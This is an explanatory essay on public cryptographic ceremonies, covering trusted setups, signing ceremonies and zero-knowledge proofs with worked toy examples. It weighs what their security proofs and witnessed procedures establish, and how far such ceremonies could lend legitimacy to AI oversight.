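# Public cryptographic ceremonies and the legitimacy of AI oversight

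## What a cryptographic ceremony is and what it is meant to settle

A cryptographic ceremony is a scripted procedure in which people and machines create or use a cryptographic secret under conditions that others can check. In 2016 six people spent several days producing the public parameters of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom. Afterwards they physically destroyed every laptop they had used, because anyone who recovered the secret behind those parameters could have counterfeited the currency. A few times a year ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, assembles witnesses in a guarded room, takes a device out of storage and uses the key inside it to sign data on which the authenticity of internet names depends. Both procedures are for the benefit of people who are not there, who rely on a secret they will never see and mostly could not follow the mathematics.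 A ceremony may persuade them of something other than what it proves, and this matters more when someone proposes to make a public institution, such as the oversight of AI, depend on a cryptographic key.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic keys often come in pairs. A private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. A computer derives from it a matching public key, which the owner can share with anybody because there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature, a string of bits that accompanies a file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the file since. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US standards institute NIST maintains for federal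 agencies, makes explicit that these checks depend on the owner keeping the private key secret.

A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string, the digest. Changing even one letter of the file changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest. Signers usually sign the digest rather than the file itself. Ceremonies also use digests to identify files. If the organisers publish a file's digest on the day, anyone who downloads the file years later can check that it is the same one.

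A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. In NIST's example, the owner of a signing key, a number N, can prove that N is the product of two primes of the right kind without disclosing either prime.

In March 2026 Google used the technique on a larger secret. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that the company had designed circuits with which a future quantum computer could break the cryptography of most cryptocurrencies within minutes, using about a twentieth of the hardware that earlier estimates called for. Publishing the circuits would have helped attackers, so Google released a zero-knowledge proof about a test run instead of asking readers to take its word. The proof was meant to establish that a checking program had run a secret circuit for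 one central step of the attack on 9,024 random inputs, found the right answer every time, and counted no more operations than Google stated.

### A secret to destroy and a secret to keep

Many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs require public parameters before anyone can make or check a proof. Somebody has to compute these parameters from a secret random number, in a one-time procedure called a trusted setup. Practitioners call the secret the trapdoor, or "toxic waste", and anyone who knows it can forge proofs of false statements. The secret has no honest use once the parameters exist, so the operators must destroy it.

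Some proof systems avoid the problem with a transparent setup, which uses only public randomness and never creates a trapdoor. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, calls transparent setups "obviously superior" for security. Developers still run trusted setups because the proofs that need them are the smallest and quickest to check.

A signing ceremony uses a long-lived private key that will be needed again at later ceremonies, so the key must be preserved between them without anyone accessing it. Operators usually keep it in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that can use the key without revealing it. They also require a minimum number of people from a larger group to take part in unlocking the device.

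A blog post from APNIC, the registry that allots internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes the routine. Participants first compare the serial numbers on sealed bags with those recorded at the last ceremony, and check the logs of who entered the store and when the signing device last ran. If they cannot account for something, they stop. Otherwise, someone presents the data, the required number of people authorise the key, and the device computes a signature. Then everything goes back into numbered bags, and the organisers publish the recordings.

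These two kinds of ceremony fail in opposite ways. A trusted setup fails if the secret survives. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, explains that a person who kept a currency's secret, known as toxic waste, could counterfeit money and nobody would notice. The secret can also survive by accident. Programs commonly leave a number in the computer's memory after they finish using it, and some compilers remove the instruction to erase it because the rest of the program never reads that memory again.

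A signing ceremony fails if the key's holders lose the key or if someone uses it without permission. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body of academic cryptographers, lost a key in 2025, although that key was for decrypting votes, not signing. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, three trustees each held a portion of the key for the association's online election. Decryption required all three portions, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual ballots or work out the result. One trustee irretrievably lost his portion, and the association had to void the election. It decided to require only two of the three portions next time.

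The same accident would have been a success in a trusted setup. Each participant there also holds a share of the secret, and rebuilding it takes every share, so losing one puts the trapdoor permanently out of reach. An operator who wants to keep a secret has to let a smaller group rebuild it, so that one lost share doesn't destroy it, and accept that this group could misuse it. Misuse can also be harder to spot than loss. Someone who has a signing key for an hour can sign anything, and every signature will pass the check, which is why the participants in a signing ceremony spend so much of their time on bags and logs.

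### Protocol and ceremony

Wang and colleagues distinguish a protocol from a ceremony. Cryptographers can prove theorems about the protocol but have little to offer on the rest of a ceremony. A protocol is a mathematical description of abstract parties exchanging messages over idealised channels. It comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, no adversary with realistic computing power can learn the trapdoor. For trusted setups, the usual assumption is that at least one participant kept their share secret and destroyed it. In a ceremony, people carry out the protocol with software, computers, a list of participants and a place to publish the messages. Wang and colleagues write that a ceremony aims at "operational security, verifiability and social trust".

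The security proof assumes an honest participant, and the organisers have to find one. They recruit people with conflicting interests from several countries, encourage them to write their own software, and have them work on newly bought computers that never touch a network. No theorem establishes how well these measures work. NIST similarly warns that a product can conform to its signature standard and still be insecure, and that a secure product does not guarantee the security of the system around it. Good organisation also cannot make up for flawed mathematics. Zcash's first ceremony followed a protocol that contained an error, so the parameters it produced were unsafe however carefully the six participants behaved.

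The idea of engineering the human side is older than cryptocurrency. Carl Ellison, a security researcher whose abstract appears in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), extended the concept of a network protocol to include people as nodes, along with screens, conversations and physical objects that people hand to one another. "What is out-of-band to a protocol is in-band to a ceremony," he wrote. The parts that an engineer normally leaves out can then be designed and analysed with the same methods as the rest. Ellison's definition covers any application with a user interface, whereas Wang and colleagues reserve the word for the real-world performance of a setup. His programme has made slow progress in their field, where they found that protocols are highly formal and often come with proofs, while descriptions of ceremonies tend to be loose and practitioners have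 had to invent many of the details as they went along.

### Security, evidence and acceptance

A ceremony may provide security, evidence of security for those able to check it, and acceptance by those who cannot. These are distinct, and one can exist without the others. Security means that nobody has the secret who should not and, in the case of a signing key, that the right people can still use it. A lone engineer who generated a set of parameters in an empty office and thoroughly wiped the machine would have achieved complete security but left no evidence of it.

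The evidence from a ceremony cannot fully prove that it was secure. For a trusted setup, the main evidence is the transcript, the published record of all contributions, from which anyone can recompute the checks. A correct transcript establishes that the contributions fit the protocol, but it cannot rule out that the participants colluded, as Wang and colleagues point out. Participants also cannot prove that they deleted ordinary digital data, since they could have copied it first (some quantum schemes avoid this problem in theory). Running the setup inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, requires trusting the chip's maker instead, and researchers have broken into real enclaves.

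Signing ceremonies provide slightly better evidence, because a fresh signature shows that the key still exists. But witnesses have to infer from the device's design, the seals and the logs that no second copy exists.

Somebody also has to check the evidence a ceremony produces. Early in 2026, hackers drained two small blockchain services, Foom and Veil, whose developers had skipped the last stage of a trusted setup. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the fault to two values in each service's public verification key. Secret random contributions should have made the values differ. Without them, the values stayed identical, which was equivalent to publishing a trapdoor. Anyone could have compared the values, and Foom had offered a bounty for breaking its system since June 2025. Well-meaning hackers reached Foom first and removed about $1.4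 million before a thief could. Veil lost its entire pool of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000.

Google's proof about its quantum circuits went wrong in another way. Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a better circuit that passed Google's own verification. The forged proof put the circuit's use of the most resource-intensive quantum operation at zero, when the circuit performed nearly six million of them. The security firm exploited bugs in the program that counted the operations and did not attack the cryptography. Google has since repaired the program, and Trail of Bits accepts that the company's scientific claims stand. But for those two weeks, the proof was weaker evidence for the claims than the people relying on it thought.

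Acceptance can change independently of both. Babbush and Neven observe that a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence as well as network security, and that alarming but baseless claims can damage confidence even when the network is secure. People who run signing ceremonies also recognize the role of confidence. The APNIC post says that "Trust comes from both the performance and the audience," and quotes an ICANN slide saying that the signing system provides security only if the community is confident that nobody has compromised the HSMs. Doubts about a signature don't make it easier to forge, so the slide is wrong if taken literally. But confidence does affect whether people use the system, and a signature protects people only if someone checks it.

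### Legitimacy, and why AI oversight raises the question

The legitimacy of an authority has two senses. In the descriptive sense, an authority is legitimate if people accept it as rightful, which a researcher can try to measure with surveys or by watching whether they comply. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it deserves their acceptance, whatever they think. A well-staged ceremony around a stolen key might lead many people to accept an authority that has no normative legitimacy. Even perfect security would not settle whether an authority deserves acceptance, because people could still ask who chose the key holders and what gave them the right to decide anything.

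AI oversight raises these questions because developers keep the inner workings of their leading models secret. To know that the model in use is the one that passed its tests, a regulator might have to rely on a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about the software it is running. Both would rest on keys and parameters that citizens cannot inspect. Google's proof already does. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the proof's outer layer as Groth16, a type that needs a trusted setup, so a reader who cannot see the circuit must also trust that somebody destroyed a trapdoor. Designers of related systems have begun to plan their own ceremonies. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a scheme for showing that a person wrote a text without exposing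 the record of how they wrote it, allows about eight minutes for each contributor and fifty or more contributors a day, with a new ceremony every one to two years. Those figures are sensible for getting at least one honest participant, but it is harder to estimate how much fifty strangers and a transcript would reassure someone who can check neither.

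## What the security proofs establish: one honest participant among many

A trusted setup is safe if at least one contributor is honest, because its trapdoor is the product of secret numbers, one from each contributor. Someone who knows all but one of these numbers cannot work out the trapdoor. Most of the protocol exists to ensure that contributors multiply what they received instead of replacing it.

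### A contribution, step by step

Most trusted setups produce the powers of tau, a string of values computed from a secret number tau (written τ), its square, its cube and so on. A longer string lets the finished proof system handle larger statements. Publishing the powers themselves would reveal τ, so the organisers encode them using a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them, and a starting element g, called the generator. Multiplying x copies of g together gives g^x, which a computer can calculate quickly even when x is enormous. Recovering x from g^x is called the discrete logarithm problem, and there is no known practical way to solve it in a well-chosen group. The organisers can therefore publish g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on without revealing τ.

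The usual procedure comes from *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017). Nearly all the ceremonies that Wang and colleagues catalogued follow some version of it. A coordinator sends the current string to the next contributor, who should first check the work done so far. The contributor's computer picks a random secret r, then raises the first element to the power r, the next to r², the next to r³, and so on. Since (g^τ)^r equals g^(τr), the string now hides the powers of τr, and the contributor did not need to know τ. The contributor attaches evidence that they know r, that the elements still hide successive powers of a single number, and that r is not zero. They send everything back, delete r and leave. The coordinator checks the evidence, adds it to the transcript and sends the new string to the next person.

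A group small enough to work through by hand shows why the evidence has to cover all of this. The powers of 2 modulo 23 (their remainders after division by 23) are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. The group therefore has eleven elements, and exponents that differ by a multiple of 11 give the same element. Three contributors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, produce a string of three powers.

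| Contributor | Secret | τ after the contribution | Published triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | (8, 6, 9) |
| Ben | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11 | (16, 9, 6) |
| Chloe | 7 | 4 × 7 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11 | (18, 8, 13) |

Ben never learns Ana's secret, 3. He takes her triple, computes 8^5, 6^25 and 9^125, and keeps the remainders 16, 9 and 6. If Ana and Chloe later collude, they know that τ is 21 times Ben's secret. But his secret could be any number from 1 to 10, and each one gives a different τ.

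In a group this small, anyone can find τ by listing the powers of 2 until 18 appears. It is the sixth power, so τ is 6. Real setups use elliptic curve groups, where the number of elements is about 77 digits long. Finding τ in a group of that size, even with the best known method for ordinary computers, would take more steps than all the world's machines could carry out.

Chloe might try to cheat by ignoring Ben. She chooses 6 as her own secret, computes 2^6, 2^36 and 2^216, and publishes (18, 8, 13). An honest Chloe would have published exactly the same values, and their structure is correct, but now she knows τ. The proof of knowledge prevents this by requiring Chloe to show that she knows the number that turns Ben's 16 into her 18, which is 7. In a real group she could not find that number without working out Ben's τ.

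A secret of zero would do as much damage. Any element raised to the power zero is 1, so the triple would become (1, 1, 1), wiping out the earlier contributions and leaving a τ that everybody knows.

Setups check the structure using curves with a pairing, an operation that takes an element hiding a and another hiding b and produces an element of a different group hiding ab. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) sets out the test for neighbouring elements. Pairing the element that should hide τ² with the one that hides τ must give the same result as pairing the element that should hide τ³ with a plain generator. If Chloe had published (18, 8, 12), her elements would have hidden 6, 3 and 10, and the test would have failed because 3 × 6 is 7 modulo 11, not 10.

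### What the closing beacon adds

Zcash's first setup used a more demanding protocol, described in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017). Participants had to commit to their secrets before anyone contributed, so that nobody could choose a secret in response to what the others had done. *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, a post by Bowe for Electric Coin Company, explains that this requirement meant that everyone had to stay available and guard their hardware until the end. One person dropping out would have stopped the whole procedure, so it could not grow beyond a handful of people.

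Bowe, Gabizon and Miers removed the commitments, which let people turn up, contribute and leave. But whoever goes last can then try many secrets and keep the one whose result they prefer. Chloe could make the triple begin with 18, or with any other element except 1. To cancel this influence, the coordinator makes one last contribution using a random beacon, a public random value that nobody can know in advance. For Zcash's second setup, according to Bottinelli, the organisers named a future Bitcoin block and applied SHA-256 repeatedly to its hash, 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) times. Such a long computation makes it hard for a Bitcoin miner to steer the outcome, because the miner would have to decide which block to publish before knowing the resulting value.

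The beacon cannot replace an honest participant, because its value is public. If Ana, Ben and Chloe pool their secrets, they know that τ is 6. If the beacon's value is then 4, they can multiply 6 by 4 to find that the final τ is 24, or 2 modulo 11. Two published claims about the beacon therefore cannot be right. Wang and colleagues write that with a secure beacon the protocol stays secure even if all the participants are malicious, and Bottinelli presents the beacon as the remedy for a last contributor who discards everyone else's work.

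The beacon also turned out to be unnecessary for its real purpose, at least in Groth16, which has the smallest proofs of any widely used proof system. Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues proved in *Snarky Ceremonies* that the bias a last contributor can introduce is too slight to help a forger. Their security proof therefore needs no beacon, unlike the 2017 proof, which depended on an unbiased string. It also covers setups that used a beacon, because they treat the beacon as one more malicious participant. This is reassuring, because many organisers took their beacon from the hash of a recent block, which miners can influence.

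They also found that the 2017 protocol unnecessarily required contributors to provide a proof of knowledge bound to the entire transcript so far. Ethereum's setup did not require this. *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, a review of that setup's design, describes a contributor who generates a key pair, updates the string and proves knowledge of the private key.

### The second phase

A powers-of-tau string can serve any statement up to a certain size. Groth16 also needs parameters for one particular circuit, which is the statement written out as a network of additions and multiplications. Bottinelli illustrates the step with the polynomial 3x + 1 in place of a circuit, and the toy group can handle it. To hide 3τ + 1 in an element, anyone can cube Chloe's 18 and multiply by 2, which gives 3 modulo 23. No knowledge of τ is necessary. (It checks out: 3 × 6 + 1 is 19, or 8 modulo 11, and the eighth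 power of 2 is 3.)

Groth16 then requires another secret, delta, which contributors build up in the same way as τ. Bingol's *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters* describes this round in full. Each contributor divides the circuit's elements by a fresh secret and proves knowledge of it, and anyone can check the result with pairings. The developers of Foom and Veil skipped this round. Any change to the circuit requires running it again.

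The security proof requires at least one honest contributor in each phase. Projects often reuse a public string for the first phase and recruit only for the second. *zkLogin* (2024), a scheme for signing in to a blockchain with an existing web account, reused a string with 80 contributions and ran its own second phase with invited participants. If a project did the same with six second-phase participants, a forger would need to corrupt only those six, even if all 80 first-phase contributions were honest.

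### What the theorem promises

Kohlweiss and colleagues define security against an attacker who can take part in the setup as well as attack the finished system. They prove that if the parameters pass the public check and each phase had at least one honest contributor, such an attacker cannot get a checker to accept a proof without knowing data that make the statement true.

The proof assumes that variants of the discrete logarithm problem are hard, and it relies on two idealisations. One treats the outputs of hash functions as truly random. The other, the algebraic group model, assumes that attackers can produce new group elements only by combining ones they have already seen. Real attackers are not bound by these limits. Still, Bingol argues that the analysis improves on the one from 2017, which did not consider what an attacker might learn during the ceremony. The algebraic group model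 is also the weakest idealisation in which anyone has proved Groth16 secure, so a user who accepts Groth16 has already accepted that model.

The reliance on discrete logarithms is a larger concern over time. The published string contains g^τ. A quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve keys, the kind Google designed its circuits for, could compute τ from that value even if every contributor had destroyed their secret.

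Privacy does not require an honest contributor. Bowe and colleagues note that their protocol keeps its zero-knowledge guarantee even when every participant is malicious, and Kohlweiss and colleagues obtain the same guarantee for Groth16, provided the parameters pass the public check. If everyone in a Zcash setup had conspired, they could have counterfeited coins but could not have seen who paid whom.

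### How far numbers help

The theorem does not establish how likely it is that an honest contributor took part. Suppose that each contributor is independently compromised with probability 0.9, whether through malice, malware or carelessness. The trapdoor is exposed only if all n contributors are compromised, which has probability 0.9^n. For six contributors, the number in Zcash's first setup, this probability is 0.53. For 87, the number in the first phase of its second setup, it is about 0.0001, so a large group can produce a reliable setup even if each member is very unreliable.

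The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that participants are compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as a faulty program they all run, compromises everyone at once, the total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^n.

| Contributors | Risk if independent | Risk with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 44 | 0.0097 | 0.020 |
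| 87 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | less than 10^-45 | 0.0100 |

The risk never falls below 1%, however many people contribute. From the 44th contributor on, the shared cause accounts for most of the risk, and recruiting more people to run the same program hardly reduces it. The 1% is illustrative, but shared causes are easy to find. Bottinelli points out that a flaw in how random numbers are generated would make the whole setup worthless even if everyone behaved honestly. He recommends that participants use programs written independently in different languages, or at least run the same code on different hardware. If two such programs each have a 1% chance of leaking secrets, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both leak is one in ten thousand. Using two programs helps only if each had at least one user who was not compromised in some other way.

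Organisers can also try to lower the 1%. Sigma Prime's *Ethereum Foundation KZG Ceremony Security Assessment* covered the coordinating server and the official web page, the software shared by everyone who contributed to Ethereum's setup through the website. Such an audit probably improves the security of a large setup more than another ten thousand contributors would, although Sigma Prime expressly does not guarantee the code.

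### What no proof covers

Nobody can prove that they deleted a secret. *Why and How zk-SNARK Works* (2019), a tutorial on these proof systems, presents the many-party setup as a workaround, because anyone who distrusts the other participants can join and delete a secret of their own. Those who do so can be nearly certain that at least one participant was honest, provided their own computer was secure, but everyone else has to take that on trust.

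The mathematics also does not show that the contributors are different people. A transcript with 87 entries might come from eight people, one of whom submitted 80 of them. Using the same 0.9 per person as before, the risk would then be 0.43 instead of 0.0001. The extra entries do no harm in themselves, but they inflate the number that outsiders find persuasive. Ethereum Foundation's *announcing kzg ceremony* (2023) asked contributors for a GitHub account or an Ethereum address that had already sent at least four transactions. It said this was to prevent spam, but one person could hold several of either.

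The finished parameters also have to reach the software that people use. An operator could run the setup correctly and then install different parameters made in private. In *zkLogin*, participants compare the hashes they received with the published transcripts. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* proposes pinning the verification key, or building its value into the programs that check proofs. The key is only 1.1 kilobytes, so it adds little to a program's size. Someone still has to confirm that the key in the program matches the one in the transcript, and that the program on their own machine is the one whose code they read.

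### Who has to check the final string

Bowe, Gabizon and Miers expected few people to verify the updates to a string. Verifying a single update for a circuit of 2^21 (about two million) multiplications could take 55 minutes, and at that rate a transcript of 87 updates would take more than three days. They wrote that "the verification is not run by individual users"; the coordinator would do it, along with anyone else who wanted to.

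Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, argues that this is too relaxed, and that simple attacks become possible unless either every end user or every participant verifies the final string. If the end users don't all verify it, every participant must, because the theorem needs only one honest participant but nobody knows which one that is. Suppose that Ben is the honest contributor and doesn't look at the result. A corrupt coordinator accepts his contribution, discards it and carries on from Ana's string with Chloe's help. The published transcript is valid, and Ana and Chloe, who could tell that Ben is missing, are part of the plot. The final τ is the product of secrets that the plotters know. Ben could have exposed them by looking for his own entry, so the assumption has to be that someone was honest and also came back to check.

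The privacy guarantee holds only for parameters that pass the public check. End users who make proofs with unchecked parameters could leak the data they meant to hide, because the parameters might be malformed. Even after running the check, users cannot tell from the parameters alone whether the coordinator dropped an honest contributor, so their check doesn't fully replace Ben's.

Baghery also offers a faster check. Verification is slow because it requires a very long series of pairing comparisons between neighbouring elements. A verifier can instead give each comparison a random weight, add them up and test only the total, which will almost certainly be wrong if any comparison was wrong. Baghery batches and aggregates the checks along these lines and reports that verification becomes practical even for large ceremonies. When the total fails, a recursive version of the check narrows down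 which contribution was at fault. This removes most of the reason for not checking, though a user still has to choose to run the program and trust whoever wrote it.

### Setups without a coordinator

The coordinator in the standard protocol holds no secret and can't forge anything alone, but can turn contributors away or drop them. In *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (2022), Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues replaced the coordinator with a smart contract, a blockchain program that no single operator can alter. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can contribute. The contract checks each update and stores the new string, and the result is secure if at least one contributor was honest.

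The difficulty is the fee, which Ng and colleagues put at about $315 for each contribution to a string of only 2^10 (1,024) elements, while Ethereum needs strings of 2^12 to 2^15. They cut the cost by having the contract accept an update after only the cheap checks, that the contributor knows the secret and that it isn't zero. Anyone who later finds a malformed element can submit a short proof that it does not fit its neighbour, and the contract then reverts to the last good string. This makes strings of up to 2^15 elements feasible, but it still has Baghery's problem of relying on somebody to watch.

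Even the less demanding checks use more than 10,000 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation) per contributor, so checking the roughly 140,000 contributions to Ethereum's setup would have used over 46 times what fits in one block. Ng and colleagues therefore also let an operator bundle many contributions into one update. This reintroduces the risk that someone could drop a contribution, so they add a test that lets contributors confirm that their own secret went into the result.

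In an early version of the test, a cheating operator could cancel out an honest person's contribution by listing a second public key constructed to offset theirs. The person would still find their own key on the list. Requiring a signature for every listed key prevents this, because nobody can sign for the cancelling key.

*Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (Hassan and Rouhani, 2026) proposes that the computers running a blockchain network repeat the setup at regular intervals, with a random selection taking part each time. In simulations, the rounds finished on schedule even when some machines dropped out or sent bad contributions. Regular renewal limits how long a broken string stays in use, but it also creates more strings that could be broken. With 20 machines per round and the same pessimistic 0.9, each round has a 12% chance of exposing its trapdoor, and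 the chance that at least one of twelve rounds does so is 79%. Adding new contributions to the existing string would reduce this risk, since a single honest contributor at any time protects all later versions.

In the paper's design, participants commit to their secrets at the start by publishing hashes, then reveal the commitments in the final step. If this meant publishing the secrets, anyone could multiply them together and obtain the trapdoor. Participants also delete their secrets as soon as they have contributed, so they would have to open the commitments in some other way.

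### Setups without a secret

A transparent setup makes all of this unnecessary, but the proofs are larger or slower. Wang and colleagues compare methods for committing to a polynomial, the component that takes up most of the space in many proof systems. The figures below come from applying their formulas to a polynomial of degree 2^20, about a million.

| Method | Setup | Elements in a proof | Work to check it |
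|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | trusted | 1 | constant |
| Bulletproofs | transparent | 40 | grows in proportion to the degree |
| Dory | transparent | 120 | grows with the logarithm of the degree |
| Behemoth | transparent | 66 | constant |

Behemoth is a promising transparent method, but the prover's work grows almost with the cube of the degree. Wang and colleagues list finding a transparent method that matches KZG on every count as an open problem. FRI, another transparent method, relies only on hash functions, so the quantum attack on g^τ does not apply to it, but its proofs grow with the square of the logarithm of the degree. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for the family of proof systems that includes FRI, which need no setup but take longer to check proofs as statements grow.

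Universal setups have a trapdoor, but a single string serves every circuit up to a given size, so there is no second phase that needs its own honest participant. A proof in Plonk, a popular system of this kind, consists of seven group elements and seven ordinary numbers, compared with three group elements for Groth16. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* argues that, for its application, a universal setup is worthwhile at institutions that revise their circuits often, but that the extra work of checking proofs may outweigh this benefit for anyone who verifies 10,000 or more a day.

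*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of designs for digital currencies, applies the rule that a system without a trusted setup is preferable to an otherwise equivalent one that has it. Systems are seldom equivalent on a blockchain, because thousands of machines store and check every proof and somebody pays for each byte. A regulator that checked a few hundred proofs a day on its own server would hardly notice the differences in proof size and checking time, so it would need some other reason to accept the trapdoor that a trusted setup creates.

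## Theories of why a witnessed procedure might be accepted

A theorem about pairings and discrete logarithms can reassure only people who can follow it or run the checks. Anyone else who accepts a ceremony's result must have another reason. Social scientists, historians and security engineers have offered several explanations of why a witnessed procedure might persuade people, mostly while studying subjects such as royal processions, vacuum pumps and airport guards. They disagree about what persuades people, and therefore about which ceremonies should work.

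### Knowing that others know

In a coordination problem, each person wants to join in only if enough others do. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argues that submitting to an authority is a problem of this kind, because people are more willing to support a government the more others support it. To solve it, everyone has to receive a message, know that the others received it, know that the others know that everyone received it, and so on without end. A fact that meets all these conditions is common knowledge. In one of Chwe's examples, an email reaches the same ten people whether they are blind copied or listed openly, but only with the open list can each reader see that the other nine received it.

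An example with invented numbers shows why the extra layers matter. Suppose network operators are deciding whether to trust a new key. An operator who adopts it gains 5 if the others do too and loses 3 if they don't, so adopting is worthwhile only if the chance that the others will adopt is above 3/8. An announcement reaches every operator, but each thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the others saw it, so nobody adopts the key. Now suppose each operator knows that the others saw the announcement, but believes they are still unsure who else did. Each expects the others to hold back, so each holds back too. A public event removes both doubts, because everyone there can see everyone else watching.

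Chwe treats ceremonies as ways of producing such events. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had explained royal tours by their symbolism. Elizabeth I, for example, met townsmen dressed as the virtues. Chwe objects that symbolism would work just as well on a tiny audience. In his view, monarchs toured to reach a very large audience, in which each onlooker knew that people all along the route were seeing the same thing. Repetition in rituals serves a similar purpose, he argues, because someone who hears a phrase several times can be confident that even an inattentive neighbour heard it once.

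The theory fits the root of the internet's naming system well. A root key is useful to an operator only if the others use the same key, and they can all learn which key that is from a widely watched ceremony. Virginia Postrel likewise points out in *From weddings to football the value of communal activities* that after a presidential inauguration, everyone knows who holds the office and knows that everyone else knows. But common knowledge of which key to use does not make the key safe, because operators could all coordinate on a key that somebody had already copied.

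Viewers also have to know that others are watching. A livestream that gives no sign of other viewers is more like a blind-copied email than a public gathering. The audience that matters may also be small. In *Internet Ritual and Trust*, a post on Joho the Blog, the internet writer David Weinberger admits he had never heard of the root ceremony, which had by then taken place every quarter for ten years. If someone who writes about the internet for a living had missed it, the ceremony can hardly have been common knowledge among the general public, though it may well have been among the operators.

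If Chwe is right, a ceremony should persuade people more when they know others are watching than when they see a recording of it alone. Chwe's *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015) describes a result of this kind from a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio drama about violence against women changed attitudes when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at meetings, but had no significant effect when they heard it at home. The theory also implies that a failure in front of an audience does more damage than the same failure disclosed later in a report. Chwe points out that crowds at public executions sometimes rescued the condemned man.

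### Choosing witnesses, and writing for people who were not there

Around 1660 Robert Boyle had much the same problem as the organisers of a ceremony. He wanted people who would never see his air pump to accept his account of what happened inside a glass globe when the pump drew out the air. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), explains how he tried to persuade them.

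Boyle performed experiments in front of witnesses and, for the important ones, gave their names and qualifications. Three mathematicians, Wallis, Ward and Wren, vouched for the experiment he cared about most. His collaborator Robert Hooke wrote rules under which witnesses at the Royal Society would sign a register. Social standing mattered a great deal, and an Oxford professor was considered a more credible witness than an Oxfordshire peasant. The number of witnesses also mattered, and here Boyle borrowed an argument from criminal law, where the testimony of two witnesses could justify a death sentence even though each alone was only probably right.

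As with contributors to a trusted setup, that argument works only if the witnesses' mistakes are independent. If twenty people watch the same screen, for example, a false display can fool all of them.

Boyle also published enough detail for others to repeat his experiments, but by the mid-1670s he had heard of very few who had. Most readers had to rely on what Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing. Boyle wrote at such length and with so much incidental detail that readers could picture the scene as if they had been there. His engravings showed one particular pump instead of a generic diagram, and one included a dead mouse in the globe. He deliberately reported leaks and failed trials, since a reader who saw him admit these would be less likely to suspect him of hiding anything else. Shapin argues in *Pump and Circumstance* that this style of reporting helped to create a public for experiments.

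The scripts, logs and recordings of a key ceremony have a similar purpose. If they work as Boyle's reports did, viewers should find a recording in which a bag tears and the participants stop to deal with it more convincing than a flawless one. Viewers should also care more about who the witnesses were, such as whether they were cryptographers or passers-by, than about how many attended. If either prediction were wrong, the account would fail for this audience.

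Boyle spoke confidently about what he had observed and tentatively about its causes. Natural philosophers of his school compared nature to a clock whose hands anyone can read, though several different mechanisms could be moving them. Witnesses to a trusted setup can likewise state as fact that somebody burned a laptop, but they are guessing when they say that no copy of the secret exists.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejected Boyle's whole approach, denying that the Royal Society's rooms were public and that the pump ever emptied the globe. A sceptic could raise both objections to a key ceremony, because somebody decides who may enter the room, and everything done there depends on a sealed device working as its manufacturer describes.

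### Checks that comfort and measures that reassure

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, was more critical of official checking in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its internal controls, and managers learn to produce the records that auditors like to see. The public is reassured that an audit took place but has little idea what it covered. When a scandal reveals that the auditors missed something, people usually demand more audits.

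Much of a signing ceremony fits this description. The bags and logs let the participants check how the device was stored, but not what is inside it. If Power is right, outsiders' confidence should depend on whether a check happened and hardly at all on how thorough it was, so witnesses who only sign a form would reassure the public about as much as witnesses who test the equipment.

Critics questioned how the effects that Power described persist and change over time. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a later model in which the audit trail itself is a formative process. Applied to ceremonies, the model could mean that an organisation with years of scripts and logs will keep producing them whether or not they reassure anyone outside. A ceremony's survival for a decade would then be poor evidence that it persuades anybody.

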